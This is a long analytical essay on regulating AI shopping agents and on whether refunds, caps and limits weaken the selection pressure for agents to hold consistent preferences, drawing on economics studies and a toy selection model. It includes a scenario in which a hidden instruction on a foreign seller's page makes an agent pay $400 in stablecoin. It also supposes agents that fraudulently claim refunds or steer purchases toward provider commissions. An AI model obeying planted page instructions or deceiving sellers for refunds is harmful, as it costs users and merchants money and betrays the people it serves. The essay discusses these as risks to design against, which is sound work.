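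Something similar could work for shopping agents. Providers, payment firms and shops would write the technical rules, such as what a mandate must contain and how long a provider must keep its logs, and a public authority would approve them and hear appeals. Agent protocols currently have only the private part of this arrangement. The FIDO Alliance, which now develops AP2, consists of companies, and no regulator has to approve new versions of the protocol. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the FCA has told the industry that "it expects to be in the room", but that would give it much less power than a requirement for its approval.

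Requiring public approval delays new rules. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed rule after publishing it and can take up to 240. That is slow if attackers are already using a new kind of hidden instruction to empty wallets, so a regulator of agents would need a way to approve temporary rules quickly. Members who pay for their own supervisor may also press it to be lenient, so users would need seats on its board.

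### Infrastructure and separate markets

Rules are hard to enforce if nobody can tell whose agent made a purchase. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agent to deal with this. The paper compares them to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make a driver less likely to crash even without more driver training.

One proposal is identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A shop need not learn the user's name. A trusted third party could hold the name and release it only when the law requires, or just confirm that a real person is responsible. Certificates would attest to facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has granted, and anyone dealing with the agent could check them. Chan and colleagues also suggest channels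 that separate agents' traffic from other traffic to a website, systems for reporting incidents, and rollbacks that undo an agent's mistaken actions.

These proposals have limits, some of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone can strip identity data from a message, and an agent ID is useless with shops that don't recognise it. The UK has no official definition of agent identity, and companies there have begun setting their own standards. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review warns that these may not work together. Rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, but someone still has to decide when a purchase should be undone. Knowing who someone is also doesn't make them honest, since the shop with the false stock notice may have a registered name and address.

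In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify markets for agents by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily money and trouble can pass between them and the human economy. They expect a large, permeable market to emerge without intervention, and warn that failures among agents could spread to everyone else. They discuss designing more controlled markets instead. In one, each user's agent would start with the same amount of a special currency and bid for scarce resources, so that richer users couldn't simply outbid everyone.

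Given 100 credits in such a market, the headphones agent would be broke after 50 swaps with a counterparty that charges two credits a swap, so equal budgets don't protect agents that trade badly. If nobody can turn credits into dollars, though, the provider learns about the cycle without the user losing any money. But a sealed market can't deliver a dishwasher. Once credits buy real goods, users will want to sell credits for cash, and the agent can lose its user real money again. Somebody must also run the market, decide who gets in and set the starting budgets, and a company doing this would have the same conflicts of interest as any other marketplace owner. Sealed markets look most useful for testing agents and for sharing things like computing time inside one organisation.

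### A foreign seller, an independent agent and no card

The hardest purchases to police are those that none of these bodies clearly covers. Suppose a user in Britain has an agent, made by a small British company, that can buy from any shop. It finds a dishwasher on a website run from a country whose authorities rarely help foreign regulators. The page contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to pay in a dollar stablecoin, and the agent sends $400. The machine that arrives is a cheaper model worth $150, and the seller doesn't answer emails.

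UK consumer law can apply to a foreign shop that sells to people in Britain, so the CMA could pursue the seller, but it would struggle to collect a fine. It could ask a court to order a hosting company to remove the page, and the seller could reopen at a new address. A buyer in France would do little better under the EU proposals. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU, but a fraudulent seller will ignore that duty. The Commission would act only in cases with a major impact across the single market. A fine of 6% of turnover would be only €30,000 for a seller with a turnover of €500,000.

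There is no chargeback, because no card network has a contract with the seller for this payment. The seller has its own website, so no marketplace can expel it. The stablecoin's issuer might freeze the $400, but only if the police asked before the seller moved it.

That leaves the British agent provider, the one company in the chain that a British regulator can easily reach and that could have stopped the payment. The FCA would have to decide whether moving a customer's stablecoins puts the provider inside its remit. Either way, the most useful rule would require an agent to ask the user or place the money in escrow before making an irreversible payment to a seller the user has never dealt with. If half of users would spot the problem and answering takes 25 cents' worth of their time, asking is worthwhile when more than one in 500 such purchases would lose the user $250.

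A provider that followed this rule might lose customers to one that didn't, which is a reason to make it compulsory. The rule would also have to cover wallets, because some people run agents themselves on open-weight models and have no provider. A wallet company can enforce the check whatever model the agent uses. People who hold their own keys, in software that no company operates, will have to set the limit in the wallet themselves before letting the agent spend.

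## Whether protection made human consumers less consistent

Refund rights, fee limits and price caps have protected human buyers for decades. If these protections let people stay inconsistent, economists have some chance of detecting it, because they have measured how consistently people choose, how much money inconsistency costs them and how much people learn from losing money.

### How inconsistent shoppers are

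A household's purchases can be inconsistent. Suppose a packet of coffee costs $5 and a packet of cereal $4 in March, and a household buys five coffees and three cereals for $37. It could have bought three coffees and five cereals for $35, so it seems to prefer the basket with more coffee. In April the two prices swap, and the household buys three coffees and five cereals for $37, although its March basket would now cost only $35. Each month it paid $2 more than the other basket would have cost, so no fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both choices.

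Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, put a price on such contradictions. They imagine a trader who buys each basket in the month when it is cheap and sells it to the household in the month when it is dear. The trader makes $2 on each basket, or $4 on total spending of $74, so the household's "money pump index" is 5.4%. For baskets x and x′ bought at prices p and p′, the index is

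[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] ÷ [p·x + p′·x′]

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p.

Echenique and colleagues applied this index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. Grouping the purchases into 26 four-week periods gave 325 pairs of periods to compare. About 80% of the households (396) contradicted themselves at least once, though the median number of contradictory pairs was only two. The index averaged about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

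The loss of $12.80 a month is hypothetical because the trader is fictional, and it applies only to periods that contradict each other. Some of the contradictions may not be real either. The data record shelf prices, but 14% of purchases took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors about as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was perfectly consistent. They had to assume errors one-fifth as large before even 5% of the contradictions looked genuine. They acknowledge that their test is biased toward finding people consistent.

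Shopping data can also make a household look more consistent than it is. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their food budgets at random, and only three or four of the 494 contradicted themselves. A lack of contradictions in such data is therefore weak evidence that a household has stable preferences.

An experiment avoids the problem of coupons because the researcher sets the prices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 Dutch adults make 25 choices online. In each choice, the participant divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that changed each time. The computer later picked one choice and one of its two accounts at random, and the participant received 25 cents for each point in that account.

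A person's consistency score is the fraction to which all their budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. The household buying coffee and cereal would score 0.946, because cutting its budget from $37 to $35 removes the conflict. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in a similar experiment, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Echenique and colleagues had found the same age and income patterns among supermarket shoppers.

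A person can score high and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the same account each time is perfectly consistent, but often buys the more expensive points for no reason. When Choi and colleagues also counted this sort of mistake, the average score fell to 0.733.

Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, after allowing for income, education, age and family structure. Also allowing for the household's income in earlier years barely changed this. The estimate is imprecise, though, because the main analysis covers only 517 households.

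Nobody in the study was running a money pump on anyone, so this result doesn't show what inconsistency costs. Choi and colleagues think the score reflects a general ability to make decisions, which would also help someone choose a mortgage or save for a new roof. Some of the influence may also run the other way, since money worries can make it harder to concentrate on an online task. The two studies show that people are somewhat inconsistent, and that this probably costs them little in a supermarket.

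### Whether markets punish inconsistency

Mistakes cost shoppers little partly because a supermarket charges everyone the same price. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In a competitive market the mistake is harmless, because this person pays the same price as everyone else. It becomes expensive if the person believes that only one farm's apples work and the farmer knows about this belief.

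Laibson extends the point to Dutch books, sets of bets or trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, this person gives the present twice the weight of each later day, so that today's aim is to maximise

ln(c₁) + ½[ln(c₂) + ln(c₃)]

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts eaten on the three days. Today, the person wants tomorrow and the day after to be equal. Tomorrow, the person will want to eat twice as much at once as on the last day, but doesn't foresee this change of mind.

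A trader with no competitors can exploit it in two steps:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the first trade, on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the second trade, on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

The person accepts each trade because it looks at least as good as refusing, and ends up with less food on every day. The trader keeps about a third of a unit. If several traders compete, they offer better terms until none of them makes a profit. The person can then swap half a unit of day 2's food for half a unit of day 3's, change their mind the next day and swap it back, ending with 3, 2 and 1 again.

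Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that nobody in their model of a competitive economy makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever false beliefs they hold about their own future behaviour. If real markets were like this, they would put very little pressure on people to become consistent, even without consumer law.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015), people must know current and future prices, and their enjoyment of food on one day must not depend on what they eat on another. Habits break the second condition, and Laibson and Yariv themselves construct an economy where it fails and a Dutch book survives competition. Selden and Wei find another class of preferences that is also safe from Dutch books, so the second condition is sufficient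 but not necessary.

Trading must also be free. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found that transaction costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. If each swap in the food example cost 0.05 units, the person who swapped and swapped back would lose 0.1 units.

Even where Dutch books are impossible, people can trade themselves into a worse position. Laibson changes the starting amounts to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 and supposes that the person does foresee the change of mind. The person knows they will eat into the last day's food tomorrow, so they take more today, and competitive trading leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody else has taken any food. But by the person's own preferences on each of the three days, the starting amounts were better.

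*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) describes a mistake that a market can exploit. Buyers in the paper decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by looking at one person who already bought one, and they buy if that person did well. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $30 one time in four. It is worth $7.50 on average, but anyone who looks at a winner will buy it. The paper also shows that a market can exploit the same mistake over time, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value.

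Rubinstein and Spiegler's result does not contradict Laibson and Yariv's, because it concerns a different mistake. Laibson and Yariv's consumers know what things cost and mispredict only what they will want later. Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers misjudge the ticket they are buying, and they can't learn from its competitive price that the winner was lucky.

Hidden charges are a more everyday case. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 that would use $2,400 of ink in four years at the recommended 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page at the time of purchase. Competition lowers the price of the printer, which customers look at, but leaves the price of the ink high.

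A firm may not profit from telling a rival's customers about hidden fees. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of the customers run up $80 in fees they hadn't expected. Competing banks can then charge $60 for the account. The careless customers pay $140, while the careful ones pay $60 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees. A bank with no hidden fees has to charge $100. If it teaches a rival's careless customer about the fees, that customer is better off staying with the rival and avoiding them, for a total of $70. Laibson calls this the curse of education. So customers in a market can lose money through some mistakes for years without any firm having a reason to correct them.

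### Whether losses teach

Nau and McCardle (1991) described it as conventional wisdom that traders who exploit irrational behaviour exert selective pressure in favour of rational agents. Such traders can bankrupt a human consumer, but they can make the consumer more rational only if the consumer learns from the loss.

There is good evidence that people learn from trading. In *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?*, List studied the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. If a researcher hands out mugs and chocolate bars at random, about half of the recipients should want to swap, but usually far fewer do. In two real marketplaces, List found that people with more trading experience behaved more as standard economic theory predicts.

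Experienced traders might never have had the bias. List tested for this and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. In a later experiment, he gave people market experience instead of relying on those who had sought it out, and found that experience alone could remove the bias (List 2011, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*).

List's findings are strong evidence that trading experience reduces the endowment effect, but weaker evidence that losses do. The effect mostly makes people refuse good trades, so they miss gains rather than lose money. Traders may lose the bias by getting used to parting with things, or by watching how others trade. List also didn't test whether the traders became more consistent in general, for example when choosing insurance.

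Credit-card fees come closer to a clean test, because a cardholder who makes a mistake pays for it and sees the charge on the next statement. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed four million monthly statements. Paying a fee one month reduced fee payments the next month by 40%, and monthly fees fell by 75% over the first four years of an account. An earlier version of the paper puts fees for late payment, cash advances and exceeding the credit limit at $15 a month on a new account, so a 75% fall would bring them below $4.

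However, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that each month cardholders forget 10% or more of what they have learned from paying fees. If the 40% reduction shrinks by a tenth every month, it is down to 21% after six months and 11% after a year. People on higher incomes learned twice as fast as those on lower incomes and forgot half as fast.

If consumers need repeated losses to remind them of a lesson, protecting them from those losses may lead them to forget it. But the effect depends on what they learned. A cardholder who pays a $30 late fee and then sets up an automatic payment has solved the problem without becoming more attentive, let alone acquiring a consistent ranking of outcomes. The automatic payment would also keep working if a law abolished late fees.

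### A price cap that leaves buyers less informed

Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou (2008), in *Consumer protection and the incentive to become informed*, show how protection could reduce the effort people put into shopping. A cap on prices makes it less risky to buy without comparing. If enough buyers stop comparing, shops have less reason to compete, and prices can rise despite the cap.

In a standard model, two shops sell the same kettle. Each kettle costs the shop $100, and nobody will pay more than $200 for one. Comparing the two prices takes $9.33 worth of a buyer's time. Buyers who compare go to the cheaper shop, and the rest pick a shop at random.

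Neither shop can settle on a fixed price. If it did, its rival could charge a dollar less and win everyone who compares. So both run unpredictable sales. A shop can always ignore the bargain hunters and charge its share of the other buyers the maximum, and competition leaves it with no more profit than that. The average mark-up is therefore

average mark-up = (1 − share of buyers who compare) × maximum mark-up

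With no cap, the market can settle with 80% of buyers comparing. The average mark-up is then 0.2 × $100 = $20. In this model, comparing saves a buyer 9.3% of the $100 maximum mark-up, or $9.33, which equals the cost of comparing.

Suppose the government now caps the price at $192. If 80% of consumers still compared, they would save only 9.3% of $92, or $8.58. That is less than the $9.33 that makes comparing worthwhile, so some stop. With fewer people comparing, the shops hold fewer deep sales and the gap between a lucky and an unlucky purchase widens, until comparing saves $9.33 again. That happens when about 72% compare, and the average mark-up is then 0.28 × $92, or about $26.

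| Highest possible price | Buyers who compare | Average price | Price paid by those who compare | Price paid by those who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (no cap) | 80% | $120 | $118 | $127 |
| $192 | 72% | $126 | $123 | $133 |
| $185 | None | $185 | – | $185 |
| $115 | None | $115 | – | $115 |

A cap of $185 hurts shoppers. However many of them compare prices, the saving from comparing never reaches the $9.33 that would make it worthwhile, so nobody compares and both shops charge the full $185. A cap of $115 also stops people comparing, but it leaves shoppers better off than no cap would, because they pay less and save time. Whether a protection weakens people's incentive to take care is therefore a poor measure of whether it has failed.

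Armstrong and colleagues find something similar when consumers can refuse marketing. Shops then compete less on price, and every consumer may be worse off. The published version, *Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed* (Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, 2009), reaches the same conclusions.

The buyers in the kettle example consistently prefer a cheaper kettle to a more expensive one, and stop comparing because the effort is no longer worthwhile. This is a sensible response to the cap, though their purchases might look careless. The model supports the idea that protection reduces the benefit of being careful, but has no bearing on whether it disturbs people's preferences.

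### What happened when the US limited card fees

The American CARD Act of 2009 limited several credit-card fees, including late fees and over-limit fees. It covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, so economists could use the business cards as a comparison. For instance, if fees fell by 3% of balances on consumer cards and by 1% on business cards, economists would attribute the difference, 2% of balances, to the law.

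*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2014) studied limits on credit card fees using data from 160 million accounts. The limits cut borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for people with low credit scores, saving borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Banks neither raised interest charges to make up the money nor lent less.

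These savings already include the effect of any extra carelessness. If cardholders had responded to lower fees by paying late much more often, the additional fees would have reduced the estimate. So carelessness did not cancel the benefit in the years studied.

Prices did not rise either, although they can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Capping the price of a kettle discourages shoppers from making the comparisons that keep shops competitive. The cap on late fees probably had little of this effect because few people had been choosing cards by those fees. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal and the same co-authors said that the results fit a market with limited competition and fees that customers hardly notice.

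To make cardholders more careful, the law also required statements to show how much interest they would save by clearing the balance in 36 months instead of making the minimum payment. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of account holders paying the 36-month amount rose by half a percentage point, from a base of 5.7%. The final version reports no evidence of a change in overall payments, and the disclosure helped borrowers far less than the fee limits did.

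The study measures costs, credit and repayments, but does not test whether cardholders' choices became more or less consistent, or whether they compared cards less. The earlier version also says that the researchers could not analyse longer-run effects on investment or industry structure. The study could have missed a slow decline in how careful cardholders were over ten years of never being charged a large fee.

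### How to measure the effect on consistency

Protection can reduce the benefit of being careful, as the kettle example shows. There is much less evidence that it has made anyone's preferences less consistent. Choi and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues measured consistency but did not compare protected people with unprotected ones. The CARD Act researchers made that comparison between accounts, but they did not measure consistency.

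How well people end up doing can't show whether protection made them less consistent, because protection can make inconsistent people look sensible. Laibson describes an economy in which some workers plan perfectly, some save whatever their employer suggests and some spend all they can. A government can tax everyone and pay a pension so that average spending doesn't drop at retirement, just as if everyone had planned ahead. Laibson calls this "pseudo-rationality". A researcher can still find the spenders by looking for people who retire with no savings of their own.

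A better study would give Choi and colleagues' 25 choices to people before and after a new legal protection takes effect, and to similar people it doesn't cover. Choi and colleagues' wealth estimates imply that consistency scores have a standard deviation of about 0.13. If researchers compared the groups once, they would need roughly 700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.02, which is a little less than the gap between men and women in Choi and colleagues' study. Testing the same people twice should require fewer.

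The experiment is about points in two accounts, though, and a protection might affect only the choices it covers. Supermarket data would be closer to real life. Researchers could use it to compute the money pump index before and after a change in the law, but Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues warn in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that the index's exact mean and median are impractical to calculate for large datasets.

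People who hold both a consumer card and a small-business card offer another test, because the CARD Act limited fees only on the consumer card. If protection makes people careless in general, these people should have started paying more late fees on the business card after 2009, compared with people who had only a business card. If it makes them careless only where mistakes cost less, their late fees on the business card should not have changed.

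## How much pressure toward coherence protection leaves

AI agents may respond to protection differently from human consumers, because companies can copy, retrain or withdraw them within weeks. Protection could weaken the pressure on agents to be coherent through relaxed selection, moral hazard or risk compensation. Relaxed selection can happen without anyone deciding anything, while the other two require a person or company to change their behavior.

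### Relaxed selection

Relaxed selection occurs when a change in the environment weakens or removes a pressure that had kept a trait in a population. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, gain nothing from being able to see. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) explain in *Relaxed selection in the wild* that the fate of such a trait depends largely on how much it reduces survival or reproduction. Random mutations slowly wear down a harmless trait, while selection can quickly remove a harmful one. Sticklebacks that moved from the sea to lakes with fewer predatory fish have lost much of the bony armour that slows their growth in fresh water. One population of worms lost its resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a pollution clean-up, although worms without the resistance probably also moved in from outside.

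Some traits last long after they stop being useful. Ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) suggest that behaviour often outlasts physical traits because a reaction that is never used does the animal little harm, though they note that nobody has tested this pattern quantitatively. They also distinguish relaxed selection from reversed selection, in which the trait becomes a handicap.

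Squirrels became less resistant to venom without choosing to, and shopping agents could become less consistent in a similar way. A provider might try several versions of an agent and keep whichever sells best. If protection stops the inconsistent versions from doing worse, more of them will survive, even if nobody at the company has thought about consistency.

The comparison has limits, because a finished model doesn't mutate while people use it. Coherence would fade only if retraining for some other purpose disturbed it, or if inconsistent versions were cheaper to build or run. It may also survive as a side effect of better reasoning. Tak and colleagues found that models which reason before answering choose more consistently, so a provider that improves reasoning for other purposes may gain some coherence without aiming for it. Lahti and colleagues describe a similar effect in animals, where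 a useful trait can preserve a useless one that shares its genes, but they knew of no direct demonstration in the wild.

### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A user whose bank refunds every bad purchase may stop reading the agent's approval requests, even though the agent is no more naive than before.

Insurance can also lead people to use more of whatever the insurer pays for, and the evidence for this is much stronger. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in a public insurance programme, and coverage raised people's healthcare spending by about 25% in the first year (Einav and Finkelstein 2017, *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*). Few studies have tested whether insured people look after their health less. Einav and Finkelstein suggest that this effect may often be unimportant because illness does harm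 that no insurer can compensate for. That reasoning is weaker for shopping, because someone who overpays for a dishwasher and gets every dollar back suffers much less than someone who falls ill.

Economists disagree about how much insurance affects how carefully people drive. *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* studied Israeli drivers whose employers had chosen their insurance. Each $100 reduction in what an accident cost the driver raised the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, from an average of 16.3%. Jin (2023), in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, warns that studies based on insurance claims may partly measure how often people report accidents. Jin used phone sensors to detect when drivers for a ride company were holding their phones. When changes in state rules reduced the drivers' insurance, their phone use did not detectably change. But drivers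 who often held their phones were sent a single text message warning them about the behaviour and about possible suspension if passengers complained, and they did it a third less on the first day and 15% less after a month.

Who pays for a risk has little effect on drivers who aren't thinking about it. The same may be true of users who never check what their agent bought. A provider that receives a monthly bill for refunds is more likely to notice the cost.

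Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safeguard has made them less dangerous, even if nobody else pays for the damage. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous with *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a study of the car-safety rules that the US introduced in the 1960s, such as compulsory seat belts and padded instrument panels. He found evidence that drivers had begun to take more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found no fall in total deaths.

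Later studies mostly disagree about the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasts Peltzman's result with other research in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the safety devices prevented far more deaths than it caused. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, found in American data from 1983 to 2019 that laws letting police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates show no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, though some that give more weight to populous states do.

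A user who has set a $300 spending limit might similarly let the agent try unfamiliar shops. In the protected market from the loss formula, the agent faces 10 exploitative attempts a month and loses its user $5. If trying unfamiliar shops doubled the number of attempts, the loss would rise to $10. The loss would return to the unprotected $200 only at 400 attempts a month, so risk compensation would probably reduce the benefit of protection without cancelling it.

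### A model of selection between two designs

A simple model can show how much relaxed selection might matter by itself. Each agent handles $1,000 a month. A coherent design loses nothing to exploitation, while an exploitable design loses $200 in an unprotected market and $5 in a protected one. The two designs start with equal shares of the market, and each month they grow in proportion to the money they keep. After ten months,

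coherent share = a¹⁰ ÷ (a¹⁰ + b¹⁰)

where a is the fraction of its money that the coherent design keeps each month, and b is the fraction that the exploitable design keeps.

Without protection, a is 1 and b is 0.8. Since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107, the coherent design ends up with 1 ÷ 1.107, or about 90% of the market. With protection, b rises to 0.995, and 0.995¹⁰ is 0.951. The coherent design then ends up with 1 ÷ 1.951, or about 51%.

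Coherence may also cost money, for example for extra computing time. If it costs $10 a month, *a* falls to 0.99, and the coherent design's share in the protected market is 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.951), or about 49%.

| Market | Coherent design keeps | Exploitable design keeps | Coherent share after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | $1,000 | $800 | 90.3% |
| Unprotected, coherence costs $10 | $990 | $800 | 89.4% |
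| Protected | $1,000 | $995 | 51.3% |
| Protected, coherence costs $10 | $990 | $995 | 48.7% |

The last row is an example of reversed selection. In this model, coherence spreads only if it costs less than the losses it prevents, and protection reduces those losses from $200 a month to $5.

The results depend heavily on the assumption about growth. Users probably judge an agent by how much it helps them, not by how much of their $1,000 is left. Suppose an agent saves its user $50 worth of time and money a month, and designs grow in proportion to that benefit after losses. Losing $5 a month takes away a tenth of the benefit, so the coherent design reaches 74% of the protected market in ten months. If coherence costs $10 a month, the coherent agent provides a benefit of $40 and the exploitable agent $45, and the coherent share falls to 24%. In the unprotected market, the exploitable agent would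 leave its user $150 a month worse off than having no agent, and most people would stop using it. Protection can therefore leave strong selection in place, in favour of either design.

All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how fast the use of an agent grows or shrinks in response to its losses.

### When the provider pays

In the model, the $5 monthly losses fall on separate users, who each lose $60 a year and cannot retrain the agent. If a provider reimburses a million such users, it pays $5 million a month from one budget. It could spend $20 million on a repair that halves the losses and recover the money in eight months.

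Refunds therefore preserve more of the pressure toward coherence than screening or spending limits do, because they move a loss instead of preventing it. In the formula's example, the protected agent still loses $10 a month, and the user recovers $5 of it from a shop, a bank or the provider. Whoever pays that refund has a reason to want a better agent.

Some evidence suggests that companies reduce fraud when they have to pay for it. Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, recalls security researcher Ross Anderson's comparison of British and American cash machines. American banks had to bear the cost of card fraud, while British banks could often pass it to customers. The banks used similar technology, but Britain had higher fraud losses per person.

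Moore also sorts crimes reported to the FBI by who usually pays. In 2023, victims reported losses of $628 million from crimes for which banks or other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud. They reported $11.5 billion, in fewer reports, from crimes for which intermediaries are usually not liable. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between cash machines, because the crimes differ in other ways. Investment scams and fake business invoices involve large sums, and people whose bank has refunded them may not bother to report a stolen card to the FBI.

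Moore adds that criminals move toward scams for which no large company is liable. If providers had to refund overspending but not purchases based on false stock notices, sellers would have more reason to use false notices, and providers would have little reason to train agents to doubt them.

A provider will also look for the cheapest repair, which may not make the agent more coherent. A rule against buying back headphones, for example, would save the provider money but leave the agent's preferences circular.

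### The agent, its maker and its rivals

Katja Grace describes three routes to coherence: an agent reforms itself, its makers reform it, or coherent rivals replace it. Protection affects each differently.

An agent with a record of its purchases might notice that it keeps buying back the same headphones. Protection makes the agent less likely to notice if the record contains only final balances, because these don't show refunded losses. Recording each loss and refund separately would keep the evidence.

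It is less clear why the agent would want to reform. Grace doubts that a truly incoherent agent must have a reason to do so by its own standards. The headphones agent has lost $6, but it also judged each swap worth more than the $2 it paid. To count the $6 as a waste, it has to set aside three other judgements it made just as sincerely. Its preferences may give it no more reason to remove the cycle than to add another. In arguing for coherence, Grace assumes that such agents do want to reform, and guesses that in practice they often do.

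A provider that has to refund the $6 would rather keep it, whatever the agent thinks of each swap. Making the provider pay may therefore create a clearer reason for reform than the agent's own losses did.

Reform could still take different directions. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self with less internal conflict. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen would probably settle on about twelve. But a provider can break the cycle among headphones A, B and C by reversing any one of the three preferences, and it might choose the reversal that sells more of the headphones it earns a commission on.

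Providers can also push an agent toward coherence before it spends real money. In training, it can lose points in a mock market, where consumer refunds don't affect its score. Benchmarks work similarly, but existing shopping tests don't check for cyclic preferences, so training an agent to do well on them may make it less gullible without making it more consistent.

If every bad purchase ends in a full refund, users have less reason to prefer the agent that makes fewer of them, and may choose by price or convenience. This weakens the competitive pressure on providers to make their agents consistent. Marketplaces could restore that pressure by admitting only agents that pass a consistency test. A provider whose agent failed would lose all its sales there, which could matter far more than a $5 monthly loss. Home Depot's and Walmart's rules for agents don't include such a test, and a marketplace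 that profits from inconsistent customers has little reason to add one unless it also pays their refunds.

How long humans have stayed inconsistent is a poor guide to how quickly AI agents would become coherent, because retraining a model is much easier than changing a species. Grace notes that the strength of the pressure toward coherence depends on how difficult reform is, and that computers have quickly done other things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years.

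### Is there much pressure to lose?

Counterparties who run money pumps may be so rare that protection makes little difference. If inconsistency cost an unprotected agent only $1 a month, the coherent design in the first version of the model would still have barely more than half the market after ten months. Crypto markets give this view some support, since losses there have made trading bots faster and more secretive but not clearly more coherent. An agent could also become consistent only where inconsistency costs it money.

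But inconsistent preferences can waste money even if nobody tries to exploit them, as in Grace's gym-membership example. Exploitation may also become more common as more agents shop, because a program can test thousands of them for cyclic preferences at little cost.

Small pressures can add up, but slowly. In the protected market, a coherent design that costs nothing extra would reach a 90% share after about 438 months, or more than 36 years, compared with about ten months in the unprotected market. Providers will replace their models many times in that period, so the advantage accumulates only if each new version is as consistent as the last. Advertising or a better app could also easily outweigh a difference of 0.5% a month. If coherence costs $10 a month, the small pressure instead accumulates against coherent designs.

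Protection may favour traits other than coherence. If breaking a spending limit gets an agent banned from a payment network, providers will keep the agents that obey limits, even though those agents could still be incoherent.

Refunds could also favour agents that abuse them, for example by claiming that a working dishwasher is faulty. A design that gained $20 a month this way would take about 55% of the market from an honest, coherent rival in ten months, a bigger shift than the one toward coherence in the protected market. An agent that abuses refunds well probably has to pursue money fairly consistently, so protection could encourage coherence and dishonesty together.

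Weaker pressure toward coherence might even be good for users. Grace argues that coherent agents pursue their goals more forcefully because they waste less effort working against themselves. This makes them more dangerous if their goals are wrong. A user may be safer with an inconsistent agent that loses $5 a month than with one that consistently steers every purchase toward its provider's commissions.

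### Keeping part of the incentive

Insurers have long protected people without removing every reason to be careful. In a typical American health plan that Einav and Finkelstein describe, the patient pays the first $500 of each year's costs (the deductible) and then 10% of the rest. Once the patient has paid $3,500, the insurer pays everything. The patient has some reason to limit spending, but the cost of a serious illness can't ruin them.

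A deductible for the agent's user would work badly. If the user had to bear the first $10 of each loss, a $2 headphone swap would never qualify for a refund. The user also can't repair the agent, so it makes more sense for the provider to bear part of the cost.

Suppose a provider owes its users $5 million a month in refunds and buys insurance against this cost. Its reason to improve the agent depends on how much of any reduction in losses it gets to keep:

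| Arrangement | What the provider saves if monthly losses fall from $5 million to $4 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 million | One faulty update could bankrupt a small provider |
| Full insurance at a fixed premium | Nothing | The provider has no financial reason to repair the agent |
| Provider pays the first $3 million | Nothing, because losses are still above $3 million | Only a large improvement pays off |
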